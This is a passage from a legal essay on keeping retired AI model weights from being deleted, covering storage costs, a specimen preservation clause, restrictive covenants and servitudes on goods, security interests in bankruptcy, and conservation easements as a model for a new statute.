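Amazon's long-standing US list prices roughly support the estimate. Standard storage costs about 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, storage for rarely read files 1.25 cents, and the slowest archive a tenth of a cent. At those rates, storing a two-terabyte model would cost about $550, $300 or $24 a year. One copy in the middle tier and another in the slowest would cost $324 a year, or $9,720 over thirty years. Three standard copies would cost nearly $50,000 over the same period. The slowest tier takes hours to return a file and charges for retrieval, so it is a poor choice for the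 copy used for monthly checks.

Saad asked three AI models to estimate the cost of storing Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all three gave figures under $100 a year. These estimates are weak evidence, especially as Anthropic has not published the model's size, but they are consistent. The models' estimates for keeping all the hardware that runs it were between a million and a hundred million times as high.

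Labor costs far more than storage. If security, audits and occasional restarts take $50,000 of work a year, a fund that earns 3 percent after inflation would need about $1.7 million to pay for that work indefinitely. Storing three standard copies indefinitely would require only about $55,000. A drafter who budgets only for storage will leave no money to pay people to maintain the files.

### A specimen clause

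The following clause assumes that the developer, an archive and a separate fund have signed an agreement. Schedule 1 lists the files and their fingerprints, and Schedule 2 sets out the method of proof.

> For fifty years from the date of this agreement, the Holder shall keep three complete and unaltered copies of the Files, each with a different operator, and shall not delete a copy or let one lapse. Each month the Holder shall prove, by the method in Schedule 2, that it has each copy. The Fund shall pay the Holder's reasonable costs. If the Fund runs out, the Holder may stop only after offering the Files to the Archive and allowing it 180 days to collect them. Otherwise the Holder may delete a copy only if (a) a binding order requires it, and the Holder has told the Archive where lawful and has sought to narrow or postpone the order; or (b) the Panel finds in writing that keeping the copy,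 even offline, would add substantially to the risk of mass casualties. The Holder may transfer the Files only to someone who has first promised the Archive to perform this clause.

Anyone can work out when "fifty years from the date of this agreement" ends, whatever has happened to the developer. "The Holder" means the developer at first and then each person who takes on the clause. Because the preserved copy must stay "complete and unaltered", the Holder would breach the clause by overwriting it with a fine-tuned or merged version, but may experiment on other copies. "The Files" include the software as well as the weights, because Schedule 1 lists both.

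"Different operators" must hold the copies so that closing one account can't destroy them all. The phrase "let one lapse" covers unpaid bills and decaying drives, which a ban on deletion alone would miss. "Each copy" means that three separate proofs are required, so Schedule 2 must provide for three differently encrypted files and for safe storage of their keys.

The "reasonable costs" term lets a Holder with no money of its own perform the duty. The 180 days give the Archive time to raise money or find another place to keep the files, which it would receive as a sealed copy.

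"A binding order" excludes the kind of informal pressure that may have influenced Clarifai. A developer that wants freedom to delete in such a case should say so here. "Where lawful" allows for orders that the recipient must keep secret. "Even offline" requires the Panel to consider isolation before deletion, and "add" requires it to compare the model with what dangerous people could already obtain. "Mass casualties" is deliberately narrow. It would not cover a model that is merely embarrassing, and some drafters will want to include severe damage to computer networks.

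The last sentence gives the Archive a contract with each new owner if the old owner obeys it. To enforce the duty against a buyer who never made the promise, the Archive would need a right attached to the files.

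## Restrictive covenants on model weights

A restrictive covenant is a promise that limits what an owner may do with property. Land law has for centuries allowed such promises, on certain conditions, to bind later owners who never made them. No court appears to have decided whether a restrictive covenant can attach to model weights, so a drafter has to reason from cases about a London garden, damaged fruit salad, chartered ships and patents.

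### How a promise came to bind later owners of land

In 1808 Charles Tulk sold the garden in the middle of Leicester Square and kept several houses around it. The buyer promised, for himself and later owners, to maintain the garden and keep it free of buildings. Edward Moxhay later bought the land under a deed that did not contain the promise. He knew about the promise but wanted to build anyway. In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848) the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, ordered him not to. Cottenham reasoned that land under such a promise sells for less, and that it would be unfair to let a buyer pay the lower price and resell the next day at the full price.

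*Contract-Wrapped Property* (D'Onfro, 2024) explains that before *Tulk*, a promise bound later owners mainly when it met the strict requirements of the common law courts. *Tulk* gave claimants another route, through equity, the body of law under which a judge can order someone to stop doing something.

The order depended on Moxhay's knowledge of the covenant. A buyer who neither knows nor has reason to know of a covenant generally takes the land free of it. Public land records have since made ignorance hard to claim, because the law treats buyers as knowing what a proper search would have shown.

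The promise must also concern the land, meaning it affects the land's use or value. In England, the person enforcing a covenant normally needs to own nearby land that benefits from it. In *London County Council v Allen* (1914), a council could not enforce a promise not to build because it owned no such land. American law has become less strict. Van Houweling (2008), in *The New Servitudes*, notes that the latest Restatement on the subject abandons the traditional rule that a covenant must "touch and concern" the land, although it deals with many of the same problems in other ways.

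### Duties that cost money

The buyer of the Leicester Square garden had promised not to build on it and to repair its railings, but Lord Cottenham's order dealt only with building. In *Haywood v Brunswick Permanent Benefit Building Society* (1881), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a promise to repair buildings against a later holder of the land. The House of Lords confirmed in *Rhone v Stephens* (1994) that such promises do not bind later owners.

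Lord Templeman explained in *Rhone* that a restriction deprives a later owner of a right they never acquired. A duty to repair, by contrast, makes the owner pay under somebody else's contract. A practical objection is that the cost of repairs is unpredictable and may exceed the value of the property.

English conveyancers work around the rule by having each buyer promise the seller that they will perform the duty. The chain of promises fails as soon as one owner forgets to ask for the promise, disappears or becomes insolvent. The last sentence of the specimen clause above has the same weakness, because it requires each new holder to make a promise to the Archive.

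American courts are more willing to let duties to pay follow land. In *Neponsit Property Owners' Association v. Emigrant Industrial Savings Bank* (1938), New York's highest court held a bank to an annual charge for the upkeep of roads and a beach, although the bank had acquired its plot at a judicial sale. According to D'Onfro, most legal systems confine such duties to leases and a few essentials, such as maintaining a shared wall, with the United States and Israel as notable exceptions. An American drafter might hope that a duty to pay for storage could follow weights, but would first have to persuade a court that a covenant can follow anything other than land.

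### Why goods are different

American courts have mostly refused to enforce covenants against later owners of movable goods. In *John D. Park & Sons v. Hartman* (1907), a manufacturer of medicines had made its dealers agree to resale terms, including minimum prices. A discount seller who knew of the agreements bought from one of the dealers and ignored the terms. The federal appeals court ruled for the discount seller, holding that a covenant that could run with land "will not run with or attach itself to a mere chattel" (a movable thing). An English judge had reached the same result three years earlier in *Taddy v Sterious*, where a tobacco company had printed its minimum prices on the packets.

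In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court still relied partly on the old common-law doctrine disfavoring restraints on selling goods when it held that a company could not use its patents to control printer cartridges it had already sold.

California is the main exception. In *Nadell & Co. v. Grasso* (1959), a company bought damaged containers of Kraft fruit salad and agreed to repackage the contents before selling them to consumers. It resold the containers to a second company, which put them on sale without repackaging the contents. The court enforced the repackaging term against the second company because the term protected the goodwill attached to the Kraft name.

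This looked like an oddity for sixty years, until the California Court of Appeal applied it to an Oscar statuette in *Juarez v. Ward* (2023). David Ward won the Oscar for writing *The Sting*, and in 1974 he agreed not to dispose of it without first offering it to the Academy for $10. Maira Duarte Juarez later won a judgment against him for unpaid wages and asked for the Oscar, one of his few assets. The Academy intervened, and Ward returned the statuette for $10. The court held that the agreement had created an equitable servitude, the American name for the kind of right in *Tulk*. The servitude was enforceable against Juarez because the restriction was reasonable and she had learned of it before she could take possession, so she was entitled only to the $10.

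The Art Newspaper (2023) suggested that the ruling might settle a long debate about Los Angeles art galleries, which often print on their invoices a right to buy a work back if the collector wants to resell it. The ruling also matters to anyone drafting a preservation covenant, because the servitude prevailed over the claim of a creditor, Juarez.

The Oscar decision offers only limited support for restrictive covenants on model weights. The Academy owned the statuette and gave it away on terms, whereas a developer that burdens its own weights in favor of an archive is restricting property it already has. Juarez had also told the trial court that the Academy should keep the Oscar, and she offered no expert evidence against its claim that a sale would damage the award's prestige. The decision does not bind courts in other states.

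### Should the law allow them?

Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor, opened the scholarly debate in 1928 with an article on equitable servitudes on chattels. He tried to explain why courts refused to enforce them and thought modern business might one day produce restrictions on goods that didn't restrain trade. He was less enthusiastic when he returned to the subject in 1956. In *Personal Property Servitudes* (2004), Robinson called the traditional hostility to such servitudes misguided. He accepted that there may be legitimate reasons to limit what a seller can impose on later owners, but thought these reasons applied less often than people assumed.

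The usual objection is the information cost to buyers, who have to find out what rights other people hold in a thing. Mulligan (2024) argues in *The Cost of Personal Property Servitudes* that this is harder with goods because they are small, mobile and often interchangeable. D'Onfro adds that once courts enforce some servitudes on goods, all buyers have to check for them, even when the goods they are buying have none. If checking costs $5 per item and one item in a hundred carries a servitude, buyers of a million items spend $5 million to find 10,000 servitudes.

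Klerman and Bechtold, in *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited* (also 2024), defend these servitudes and propose solving the problem with registries and tracking technology. Donald Kochan, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, mentions ship and vehicle registers as models, and QR codes and radio tags that could link an object to its entry. Beneficiaries would have to register a servitude to enforce it, and post current contact details so that an owner could offer to buy a release. Klerman and Bechtold would also charge fees for registration and renewal. The fees would make beneficiaries take account of the search costs they impose on strangers, and servitudes that nobody valued would lapse.

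Weights suit this proposal better than most goods do. A large developer may have only a few dozen retired models, and anyone buying them will employ lawyers to investigate the purchase. The renewal fees are a bigger problem, because a covenant's survival then depends on whether its beneficiary can pay. An archive with no income might let a valuable covenant lapse, and the historians who would want the model in 2060 cannot contribute to the fees now.

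Kochan argues that the seller's self-interest is another safeguard, because a burden lowers the property's price and a rational seller will not impose one without good reason. That works when the seller bears the loss, but a developer close to insolvency passes it on to its creditors. Ward's promise to the Academy similarly ended up costing his former housekeeper far more than it cost him.

Another objection is that restrictions let past owners control how later owners use property, which Van Houweling calls the problem of the future. People who write restrictions cannot foresee what later owners will need. D'Onfro warns that obsolete terms could legally bar people from using goods that still work and send those goods to landfill. Courts can release land from a covenant when conditions have changed enough, which partly addresses the problem for land, but D'Onfro finds no equivalent for goods.

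The complaint about waste largely does not apply to a covenant against deletion, which is meant to stop an owner from destroying something. D'Onfro gives the example of *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust* (1975), in which a Missouri court stopped executors from following a dead owner's instruction to destroy a house, because the loss would have harmed the neighborhood. But a preservation covenant still ties up some money and attention, so the fixed term and safety exception in the specimen clause should make a court more comfortable enforcing it.

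Restraint of trade is the easiest objection to answer. The manufacturer in *Hartman* wanted to stop discount sellers from competing on price, but a holder who is barred from deleting weights can still sell them at any price, license them, run them or build a competing product.

D'Onfro nevertheless wants courts to refuse all servitudes on goods. She is concerned that manufacturers are already creating them through contract terms. Tamko, which makes roofing shingles, wraps its terms around the packages and claims that they bind homeowners. In 2018 a federal appeals court held homeowners to Tamko's arbitration clause because their roofers had opened the packages. Lawyers in such cases argue about whether a contract exists, so judges seldom hear that property law might forbid the result. If a new form of property is needed, D'Onfro thinks a legislature should create it. This is a strong argument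 against asking courts, but not legislatures, to create a covenant on weights.

Software license terms reach users who never dealt with the publisher. Van Houweling treats these licenses as servitudes in substance, but wants courts to distinguish between them, since a Microsoft license and a license that keeps software free to share raise different problems. Licenses are usually enforced through copyright. A user who breaks the terms loses permission to copy the program and can be sued for infringement. Even if copyright covers weights, this threat would do little to preserve them, because a company that wants to delete an old model won't mind losing permission to use it.

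Robinson points out that digital products can also have built-in restrictions, which make legal limits on servitudes less effective. Encryption can stop the holder of a file from running the model, but no software in the file can stop the drive's owner from erasing it.

### Ships, patents and copyrights

English judges have occasionally held buyers of ships to earlier contracts. In *De Mattos v Gibson* (1858) a shipowner agreed to carry a merchant's coal and then mortgaged the ship to Gibson, who knew about the agreement. Lord Justice Knight Bruce stated the wide principle that someone who acquires property knowing of an earlier contract about its use may not use it in a way that is inconsistent with that contract and materially harms the other party. The merchant obtained a temporary order but lost at the final hearing in 1859, because by then the shipowner could not afford to complete the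 voyage and Gibson had no duty to complete it for him.

The closest precedent for protecting weights in a sale is the Privy Council's decision in *Lord Strathcona Steamship Co., Ltd. v. Dominion Coal Co., Ltd* (1925). A coal company had chartered a ship for a long term, and successive buyers acquired the ship with notice of the charter. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Canada, treated the last buyer as a constructive trustee, meaning that the buyer held the ship subject to the charterer's rights even though nobody had set up a trust. The buyer therefore could not use the ship in ways the charter forbade.

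Later judges have narrowed or rejected this principle. In *Port Line v Ben Line Steamers* (1958), Mr Justice Diplock thought *Lord Strathcona* was wrongly decided. He said that even if it was right, it applied only to a buyer who actually knew of the charterer's rights, and supported only an order against using the ship inconsistently with them. In *Law Debenture Trust v Ural Caspian Oil* (1993), a dispute over company shares, Mr Justice Hoffmann held that the principle in *De Mattos* could not make a buyer carry out the seller's positive promises. An archive could therefore try to use the principle to stop a buyer from deleting model weights, but not to make the buyer pay for storing them.

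Patents and copyrights are a closer comparison because, like the information in weights, they are intangible. In *Werderman v Société Générale d'Electricité* (1881), an inventor assigned a patent to buyers who promised him a share of the profits. The buyers then transferred it to a company that knew about the promise. The Court of Appeal let the inventor's claim against the company proceed, reasoning that he had kept an interest in the patent's earnings and did not just hold a promise from the original buyers.

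In *Barker v Stickney* (1919), an author had sold his copyright to a publisher in return for royalties, and the copyright then passed to a buyer who knew of the agreement. The Court of Appeal held that knowledge alone did not make the buyer liable. The author could have protected himself by reserving a charge over the copyright, which is a right to be paid out of the property itself.

An archive that wants weights preserved has no share in any earnings, so its position is closer to this author's than to the inventor's. However, *Barker* suggests taking a charge, and American law provides a public register for such rights.

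An archive may also be able to sue a buyer for interfering with its contract, but only if the buyer knew about the contract and deliberately caused the breach. D'Onfro notes that the usual remedy is damages, which are no use once the files are gone, so the archive would have to seek an injunction before the sale closed. The claim would be weak after a bankruptcy, because a trustee who rejects a contract is using a power the Bankruptcy Code provides, and a buyer who then purchases with the court's approval has not induced anything improper.

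### Testing a covenant against deletion

If a developer and an archive sign and publish a covenant that reads "no holder shall delete these weights", a buyer who learns of it before paying has the notice that *Tulk* required. The court in *Juarez* asked only whether the person who would take possession knew of the restriction, not whether the public did. The archive should therefore write to every known bidder and keep proof that the letters arrived.

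A notice inside the files is less reliable. D'Onfro compares labels on goods to the tag in a garment, which anyone can cut out, and text stored alongside a model's parameters is as easy to remove. A public register of file fingerprints would be more durable. A buyer could calculate each file's fingerprint and look it up, which isn't possible with a physical good such as a shingle. But converting a file to another format changes its fingerprint. No law obliges buyers to search a private register, and without one, an entry there proves notice only to people who actually looked.

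The property that benefits from the covenant is harder to identify. An English court would look for something like Tulk's houses, and the court in *Nadell* also looked for a benefit to property, which it found in Kraft's goodwill. A developer could claim that deleting its models would damage its reputation for keeping its promises. But a buyer of the whole business gets that reputation along with the weights. A covenant on land ends when one person owns both the burdened and the benefited property, and the court in *Juarez* said the covenant on the Oscar would end the same way if that doctrine applied to goods.

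The benefit of the covenant should therefore belong to an archive that the buyer isn't acquiring. The archive's best argument may be that it owns something that depends on the model, such as an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that changes how a particular model behaves and is useless without that model's weights. An archive that held a model's adapters, research records and interview reports could argue that deleting the weights would make its collection less valuable. No court has accepted such an argument, and a court that required the covenant to benefit neighboring land would reject it.

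The wording of the covenant affects which rules it has to satisfy.

| Wording | How a court would probably classify it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "No holder shall delete these weights" | A restriction on use | A holder can lose the files by not paying for storage |
| "Every holder shall keep three copies" | A duty to act and spend money | English law will not enforce it against later owners |
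| "No holder shall transfer the weights except to someone who promises to keep them" | A restraint on transfer | Courts are especially suspicious of these, and some states reject them outright |
| "No holder shall delete the weights without first offering the Archive a copy" | A right of first refusal | The Archive must be able to take the copy and keep it secret |

The English cases on land look at a covenant's substance rather than its wording, so negative wording alone would not turn a ban on deletion into a duty to pay for storage. A holder who closes a cloud account and lets the provider erase the files has arguably deleted them, but one who runs out of money has a stronger defence.

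The right of first refusal avoids most of this trouble. It resembles the term that the court enforced in *Juarez*, and the holder never has to pay for storage indefinitely. It also weakens the complaint about control by past owners, since any holder can get rid of the weights by offering them to the archive. The holder should offer a sealed copy, to protect its trade secrets. D'Onfro proposes fallback rules for courts that insist on allowing servitudes on goods. Under these rules, restrictions on use would bind buyers who knew of them unless the terms were irrational, unconscionable or unreasonably restrictive of trade. A covenant against deletion should pass that test. But she would also let resale shops and scrapyards sell unlabeled goods free of all servitudes, and a firm that regularly resells the assets of failed technology companies might claim the same treatment.

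Because model weights can be copied, covenants on them raise difficulties that covenants on land and ships do not. Running a model creates temporary copies of its weights in computer memory, which disappear when the machine stops. If a covenant forbade deleting any copy, the holder would breach it every time they restarted a server. The covenant should instead identify a particular copy to be preserved, or forbid the holder to delete the last complete copy.

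An employee might also sell a copy to someone who has never heard of the covenant. An English court held in *Wilkes v Spooner* (1911) that someone who buys land without knowing of a covenant can resell it free of that covenant, even to a buyer who knows of it. If the same rule applied to weights, one such purchase would permanently free that copy from the covenant. This would defeat a covenant meant to limit use, but it matters less for preservation, because the original copy would still be subject to the covenant and the extra copy would make the model harder to lose. The danger is that the holder deletes the original and leaves the archive to find the other copy, whose owner has no duty to keep it.

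A bankruptcy trustee would have a stronger position than Juarez had. Section 544(a) of the Bankruptcy Code gives the trustee the rights of a hypothetical creditor who obtained a court-ordered lien on the day of the filing, regardless of what the trustee or any real creditor knew. The trustee could argue that a servitude depends on notice and that the hypothetical creditor had none. The archive could cite the court's statement in *Juarez* that a creditor takes subject to earlier interests "whether known or unknown, recorded or unrecorded". D'Onfro criticizes that part of the decision, arguing that the Academy's right worked much like a security interest and that an unregistered security interest normally loses to a creditor with a lien. A court outside California would probably find her argument persuasive.

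### Registering the duty as a security interest

D'Onfro observes that the only general register for rights in goods in the United States is the one created by Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers only security interests. An archive could use this register by making the weights collateral for the duty to preserve them. The Code allows this because its definition of a security interest covers interests that secure performance of an obligation as well as payment.

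The archive and the developer would sign a security agreement that describes the weights and the duty, and the archive would give something of value in return. The archive would then file a short notice in the state where the developer is incorporated. After that, buyers generally take the weights subject to the archive's interest, even if they never searched the register, unless the archive agreed to a sale free of it. Filing also gives the archive priority over most lenders who file later and defeats the trustee's argument about a hypothetical creditor.

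A filing lasts five years, so to cover a fifty-year duty the archive would have to renew it nine times, each time in the six months before it expires. If the archive missed a renewal, the law would treat its interest as never having been registered against anyone who had bought the weights or taken them as collateral. The register lists debtors by name, not by asset. When the weights pass to a company in another state, the archive normally has one year to file there.

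Outside bankruptcy, the security interest means that if the holder defaults, the archive could demand the files or ask a court to have them handed over. The agreement should define default to include a failed monthly proof, an unpaid storage bill or an announcement that the holder means to delete the files, because a right that arises only on deletion would come too late to save them. Lenders would dislike the archive's security interest, and a lender that had already filed would rank ahead of the archive.

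Bankruptcy stops the archive from enforcing its security interest without the judge's permission. The larger problem is that bankruptcy law treats a security interest as a way of getting paid. Under section 502(c) of the Code, the court must estimate the dollar value of any right to payment that arises from a right to a court order for performance. Section 506 then limits the archive's secured claim to the value of the property. If the sale meets one of the conditions for selling free and clear, the buyer receives the weights without the duty to preserve them, and the archive's interest attaches to the sale proceeds instead.

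Suppose a retired model sells for $3 million, no claim ranks ahead of the archive's, and the judge estimates the archive's loss at $200,000. The archive receives $200,000, and the buyer may delete the model. If the archive can't prove any loss, its interest secures a claim worth nothing, so it may receive nothing.

A fixed sum in the agreement could change the outcome. With an accepted claim of $4 million, the archive could bid that claim in place of cash and outbid a buyer offering $3 million for the weights. But a court might strike the sum out as a penalty, and the other creditors would ask why the developer had promised a charity more than the model was worth. English law also tends to treat a charge as security for money. A court can allow an administrator, who runs an insolvent company, to sell charged property if the proceeds go toward the sums secured, a condition that is hard to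 apply when the charge secures no sum. A charge is also void against a liquidator unless the company registers it within 21 days.

The archive can make this less likely by having the weights secure a duty to deliver one sealed copy instead. The trustee can then satisfy the archive in full by copying two terabytes of files, and a bidder loses very little. The archive could argue to the judge that only the copy would be the "indubitable equivalent" of its interest, a form of protection that section 361 recognizes. The judge might still decide that money was enough, and the archive would then get a small payment and no weights.

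## Preservation easements and what a version for weights would need

Charities that wanted to protect landscapes and old buildings once had much the same problem as an archive that wants to bind later owners of model weights. Courts would not reliably recognize the property right they needed, so legislatures created the preservation easement, which most American statutes call a conservation easement. It obliges every owner of a property to conserve it and lets a charity or public body enforce that duty.

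### What the common law would not allow

Suppose that in 1950 the owner of a colonial house wanted to prevent anyone from ever demolishing it. She could give the house to a historical society, but then she would have to move out and the society would have to pay for its upkeep. She could promise the society that she would preserve it, but that promise might not bind the person who bought the house from her.

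An ordinary easement, such as a right of way, benefits a neighboring plot. Common law courts recognized very few easements that stopped an owner from doing something, and they doubted that such a right could exist "in gross", meaning that its holder owned no land nearby. Covenants also required the holder to own nearby land, which is why London's council lost its case in 1914. Some charities bought a small plot next door to satisfy the rule. In 1937 Parliament let the National Trust, the English conservation charity, enforce covenants as if it owned adjacent land.

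### The Uniform Conservation Easement Act

In 1981 the Uniform Law Commissioners, who draft model laws for the American states, completed the Uniform Conservation Easement Act. By 2015, according to *What Is a Conservation Easement?*, twenty-four states had based their statutes partly on it and the other twenty-six had statutes of a different design.

Section 1 defines a conservation easement as a "nonpossessory interest" in real property (land and buildings), meaning that the holder has rights over the property without occupying it. The easement may limit what the owner can do or impose "affirmative obligations", such as a duty to repair. At least one of its purposes must come from a list that covers natural and scenic land, farming, recreation, and the historical, architectural or cultural aspects of the property.

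Only a government body or a charity with one of these purposes can be a holder. The easement may give a third-party right of enforcement to another body that would qualify as a holder. If the holder runs out of money or loses interest, the other body can sue in its place.

Section 2 covers how an easement is created and how long it lasts. Under Minnesota's 1985 version, the holder has no rights or duties until it accepts the easement and the acceptance is entered in the land records. An owner therefore can't impose the holder's duties on an unwilling charity, and a buyer who searches the records will find the easement. The easement lasts indefinitely unless the document creating it says otherwise, although North Dakota limits it to 99 years. It does not impair an existing mortgage or other interest unless the owner of that interest consents.

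Under section 3, the landowner, the holder, a third-party enforcer and anyone authorized by other law may sue. In many states the last group includes the attorney general. Section 4 removes seven common law objections.

| Objection removed by section 4 | Why it threatened a charity's right |
|---|---|
| The right is not attached to other land | The charity may own no land nearby |
| The holder has assigned it | A charity that closed could not pass on its easements |
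| It is not a traditional type of right | Courts had no established easement for a façade or a habitat |
| It imposes a negative burden | Courts accepted few rights that only stop an owner from acting |
| It imposes affirmative obligations | A later owner could refuse to make repairs |
| Its benefit does not "touch or concern" land | The public's interest in history benefits no particular plot |
| The parties lack privity, a recognized legal relationship | A later owner never dealt with the charity |

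England now has a similar statute, the Environment Act 2021, which lets a landowner agree a conservation covenant with an approved body. The covenant can require the owner to spend money, and it binds later owners once the body registers it. If the body loses its approval, the Secretary of State takes over, so somebody can always enforce the covenant.

### Inspection and payment

Many American owners donate easements partly to obtain a federal tax deduction, so tax law has shaped what easements contain. *Sec. 1.170A-14 Qualified conservation contributions*, an IRS regulation, sets the main conditions. The holder must have the commitment and the resources to enforce the easement, though it need not set aside money for this. An owner who keeps rights that could harm the property must first document its condition, for instance with maps and photographs. The holder must be able to inspect the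 property at reasonable times and to require the owner to restore it after a breach.

The usual valuation method compares what the property is worth before and after the owner grants the easement. In one of the regulation's examples, an office building in a historic district is worth $125,000 if its owner may alter the façade to enlarge it, and $100,000 if nobody may. An easement that protects the façade is therefore worth $25,000, which the owner can deduct. The deduction recovers only part of the loss. A company taxed at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent would save $5,250, and a company with no taxable profit would save nothing that year.

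The method depends on an appraiser's guess about what someone might have built, and promoters exploited this by selling shares in partnerships that donated easements at inflated values. Congress responded in 2022, and the IRS (2024) issued detailed rules. With some exceptions, a partnership now loses the whole deduction if it claims more than two and a half times its members' basis, which is roughly what they invested. *Down the Rabbit Hole* (Jay) describes a separate campaign in which the IRS disallowed deductions for gifts that supposedly failed to protect the land in perpetuity. A legislature that subsidized easements on weights would face the same disputes, and appraisers would have even less evidence to use, because retired models have no established market.

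### Getting the lender's signature

If a lender recorded its mortgage before an easement and later forecloses, the buyer can take the land without the easement. The Minnesota Board of Water and Soil Resources' *Mortgage Subordination Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the general rule as "first in time, first in right". Minnesota therefore refuses an easement on mortgaged land unless the lender releases that land from the mortgage or subordinates its mortgage, which means agreeing to rank behind the easement. In a sample agreement from the Board (2026), the lender consents to the easement and accepts a lower priority, including in a foreclosure or other court-supervised sale.

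*Guarding Easements from Mortgage Foreclosures and, if Applicable, Supporting Tax Benefits*, a guide from the Pennsylvania conservation group WeConservePA, warns that foreclosures do wipe out easements and that lenders have no duty to cooperate. If the original lender has sold the loan, the company that collects the payments may decide whether to cooperate, and WeConservePA notes that such companies sometimes reject requests without considering them.

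Tax cases show how complete the lender's agreement has to be. In the Ninth Circuit's *Minnick v. Commissioner* (2015), the owners lost their tax deduction after donating an easement over part of their mortgaged land without telling the bank. A Colorado donor signed an easement in 2003 and obtained the lender's agreement two years later. Rutgers University recounts that the IRS argued this was too late, and the courts agreed. In a case about a Chicago skyscraper, the Tax Court held that the lender must also rank behind the easement holder for insurance money if the building is destroyed, according to Tax Notes' *Partnership Didn't Meet Perpetuity Requirement for Easement Donation*.

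### Easements and covenants in bankruptcy

The leading bankruptcy case on land covenants is the Seventh Circuit's *Gouveia v. Tazbir* (1994). Kathleen Hiles owned a lot in an Indiana subdivision where a recorded covenant allowed only single-story houses. In 1976 she got zoning permission to build a music store, and her neighbors sued. A trial court held the covenant unenforceable, and Hiles hurried to finish the building while the neighbors appealed. The state appeals court ruled for the neighbors and ordered a permanent injunction. Hiles could not open her store and filed for bankruptcy. Her trustee, Gordon Gouveia, had a buyer whose offer would have paid the creditors a substantial amount if the covenant were removed.

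Gouveia argued that the covenant was an executory contract he could reject. The Seventh Circuit held that it was a property right, because the neighbors were already enjoying a subdivision without shops and neither side had anything left to perform. Gouveia also argued that the neighbors could be made to accept money, but the covenant allowed damages only if the neighbors chose them, and they had chosen an injunction. The court also rejected hardship to creditors as a reason to free the land. The creditors could have read the covenant in the land records before they lent, so freeing the land would have given them an "undeserved windfall" at the neighbors' expense.

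Other courts have followed this reasoning. Hesse reports in *How Problem Easements Can Limit Sale Rights* that a Ninth Circuit appellate panel applied it even to covenants that required the bankrupt owner to perform duties. That matters for an archive, because preserving files takes continuing work. In *In re TOUSA, Inc* (2008), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Florida treated a restrictive covenant as a property interest that would generally prevent a free and clear sale.

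Even a broad sale order may fail to remove a covenant. Mondaq's *When might a bankruptcy court's "free and clear"* describes a Nebraska golf course sold in 2005 under an order that listed easements and restrictions among the rights it ended. A year later the buyer stopped running the course, and the neighbors sued. The Eighth Circuit upheld their right to have the land remain a golf course, according to DailyDAC. Reeves gives a similar warning in *A Section 363 Sale Does NOT Transfer Property Free and Clear*, based on a case in which a city kept its right to approve who ran a car dealership.

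But trustees also win some disputes over covenants. Wolf-Smith's *Shedding Burdensome Restrictive Covenants in Real Estate Sales* cites a Michigan court that allowed a sale free of recorded covenants because their holders could be made to accept damages. Law Journal Newsletters (2019) reports that the judge in a South Carolina case allowed a similar sale on two independent grounds: changed circumstances and a genuine dispute between the parties about the covenant's validity.

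The decision hardest to reconcile with *Gouveia* came from New York in 2016. ABI's *No Such Thing as a Sure Route* explains that residents had a right of way, dating from 1922, across a site where a company built a fifteen-story building. A state court had already found that the company deliberately violated the easement. The bankruptcy judge still allowed a sale free of the easement, under a plan that offered the residents at least $50,000 in total. He reasoned that a New York court would award damages rather than order the building torn down, especially since a boardwalk now blocked the path to the beach and other streets led there.

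Both owners knew about the right they were violating when they built. The Indiana neighbors already had an injunction and still wanted a quiet subdivision, but the New York residents' path no longer led anywhere. An archive should therefore expect a judge to ask what it would lose. If it already holds a sealed copy, it will struggle to show that it is harmed much when a buyer deletes the original.

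Cases on conservation easements themselves have involved more practical matters. ABI's *In re Strieter* (2015) reports that a court approved a sale of protected land over a conservancy's objection. The easement prohibited further division of the land, but Land Trust Alliance's *In Re Strieter* (2018) explains that the owner was selling a part that was already separate. Land Trust Alliance's *In re Ronald L. Natale* (2017) concerns a land trust that won an enforcement dispute after a decade, then had to pursue its legal costs through the owner's bankruptcy.

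A gift of an easement can also survive a challenge from creditors. In *BTE Concrete Formwork, LLC v. Arbaney (In re Arbaney)* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court, D. Colorado, 2006), a creditor tried to deny a release from debts to a landowner who had donated an easement. According to the Land Trust Alliance's *In re Arbaney* (2018), the gift was not a fraudulent transfer because selling the resulting tax credit could bring in more money for creditors. A developer that placed a similar restriction on its weights today would have no such credit to sell.

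### When the purpose becomes impossible

A court can end an easement if an unexpected change, such as a fire that destroys the protected house or the loss of the protected species, has made its purpose impossible or impractical. The tax regulation allows this if the holder gets a share of the proceeds from any later sale and spends it on similar conservation. McLaughlin, in *Internal Revenue Code Section 170(h)*, treats the money as a replacement for the conservation values that the public has lost. The holder's share is fixed at the easement's proportion of the property's value when the owner made the gift. The $25,000 façade easement was a fifth of the building's value, so if a court ended it and the building sold for $200,000, the holder would receive at least $40,000.

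The law is less clear on whether the owner and the holder can end an easement by agreement. The Uniform Act lets them release it as they could any other easement, but it also leaves the law of charitable trusts intact, and that law may prevent a charity from giving away what it holds for the public. In Wyoming, a county gave up its easement over a ranch at the request of new owners, and a resident sued. In 2007 the state's supreme court held that the resident had no standing and left the matter to the attorney general. A statute for weights should settle this by requiring a court's approval for any release.

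### No easement covers weights today

All of these statutes apply to real property. Weights are not real property, so no existing conservation or preservation easement can attach to them in any American state, and neither can an English conservation covenant. An easement on a data center could stop an owner from demolishing the building, but not from erasing the drives inside.

Legislatures have restricted what owners may do with some movable things, though American courts have mostly refused to do so on their own. The federal Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 lets artists prevent the destruction of certain works of recognized stature, even after selling them. California lets some public-interest organizations ask a court to protect important works of fine art. Neither law covers model weights, but both restrict later owners who never promised to preserve the work.

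### What a statute for weights would contain

A legislature could copy section 4 of the Uniform Act almost word for word, replacing "real property" with "registered model files". The rest would need more adaptation, starting with the land records.

Buyers would need a register they could search by company name and by model fingerprint. A bidder for a bankrupt developer may not have the files yet, so a search under the company's name should list every model it has registered. A search by fingerprint would find a model's entry even if the seller had changed its name. The statute should define a standard form for the fingerprint, with the parameters in a fixed order and at their original precision, so that anyone could get the same fingerprint after converting the files to another format without losing information. Each entry should give the owner, the holder and the end date, but not the location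 of the files, because that would help thieves.

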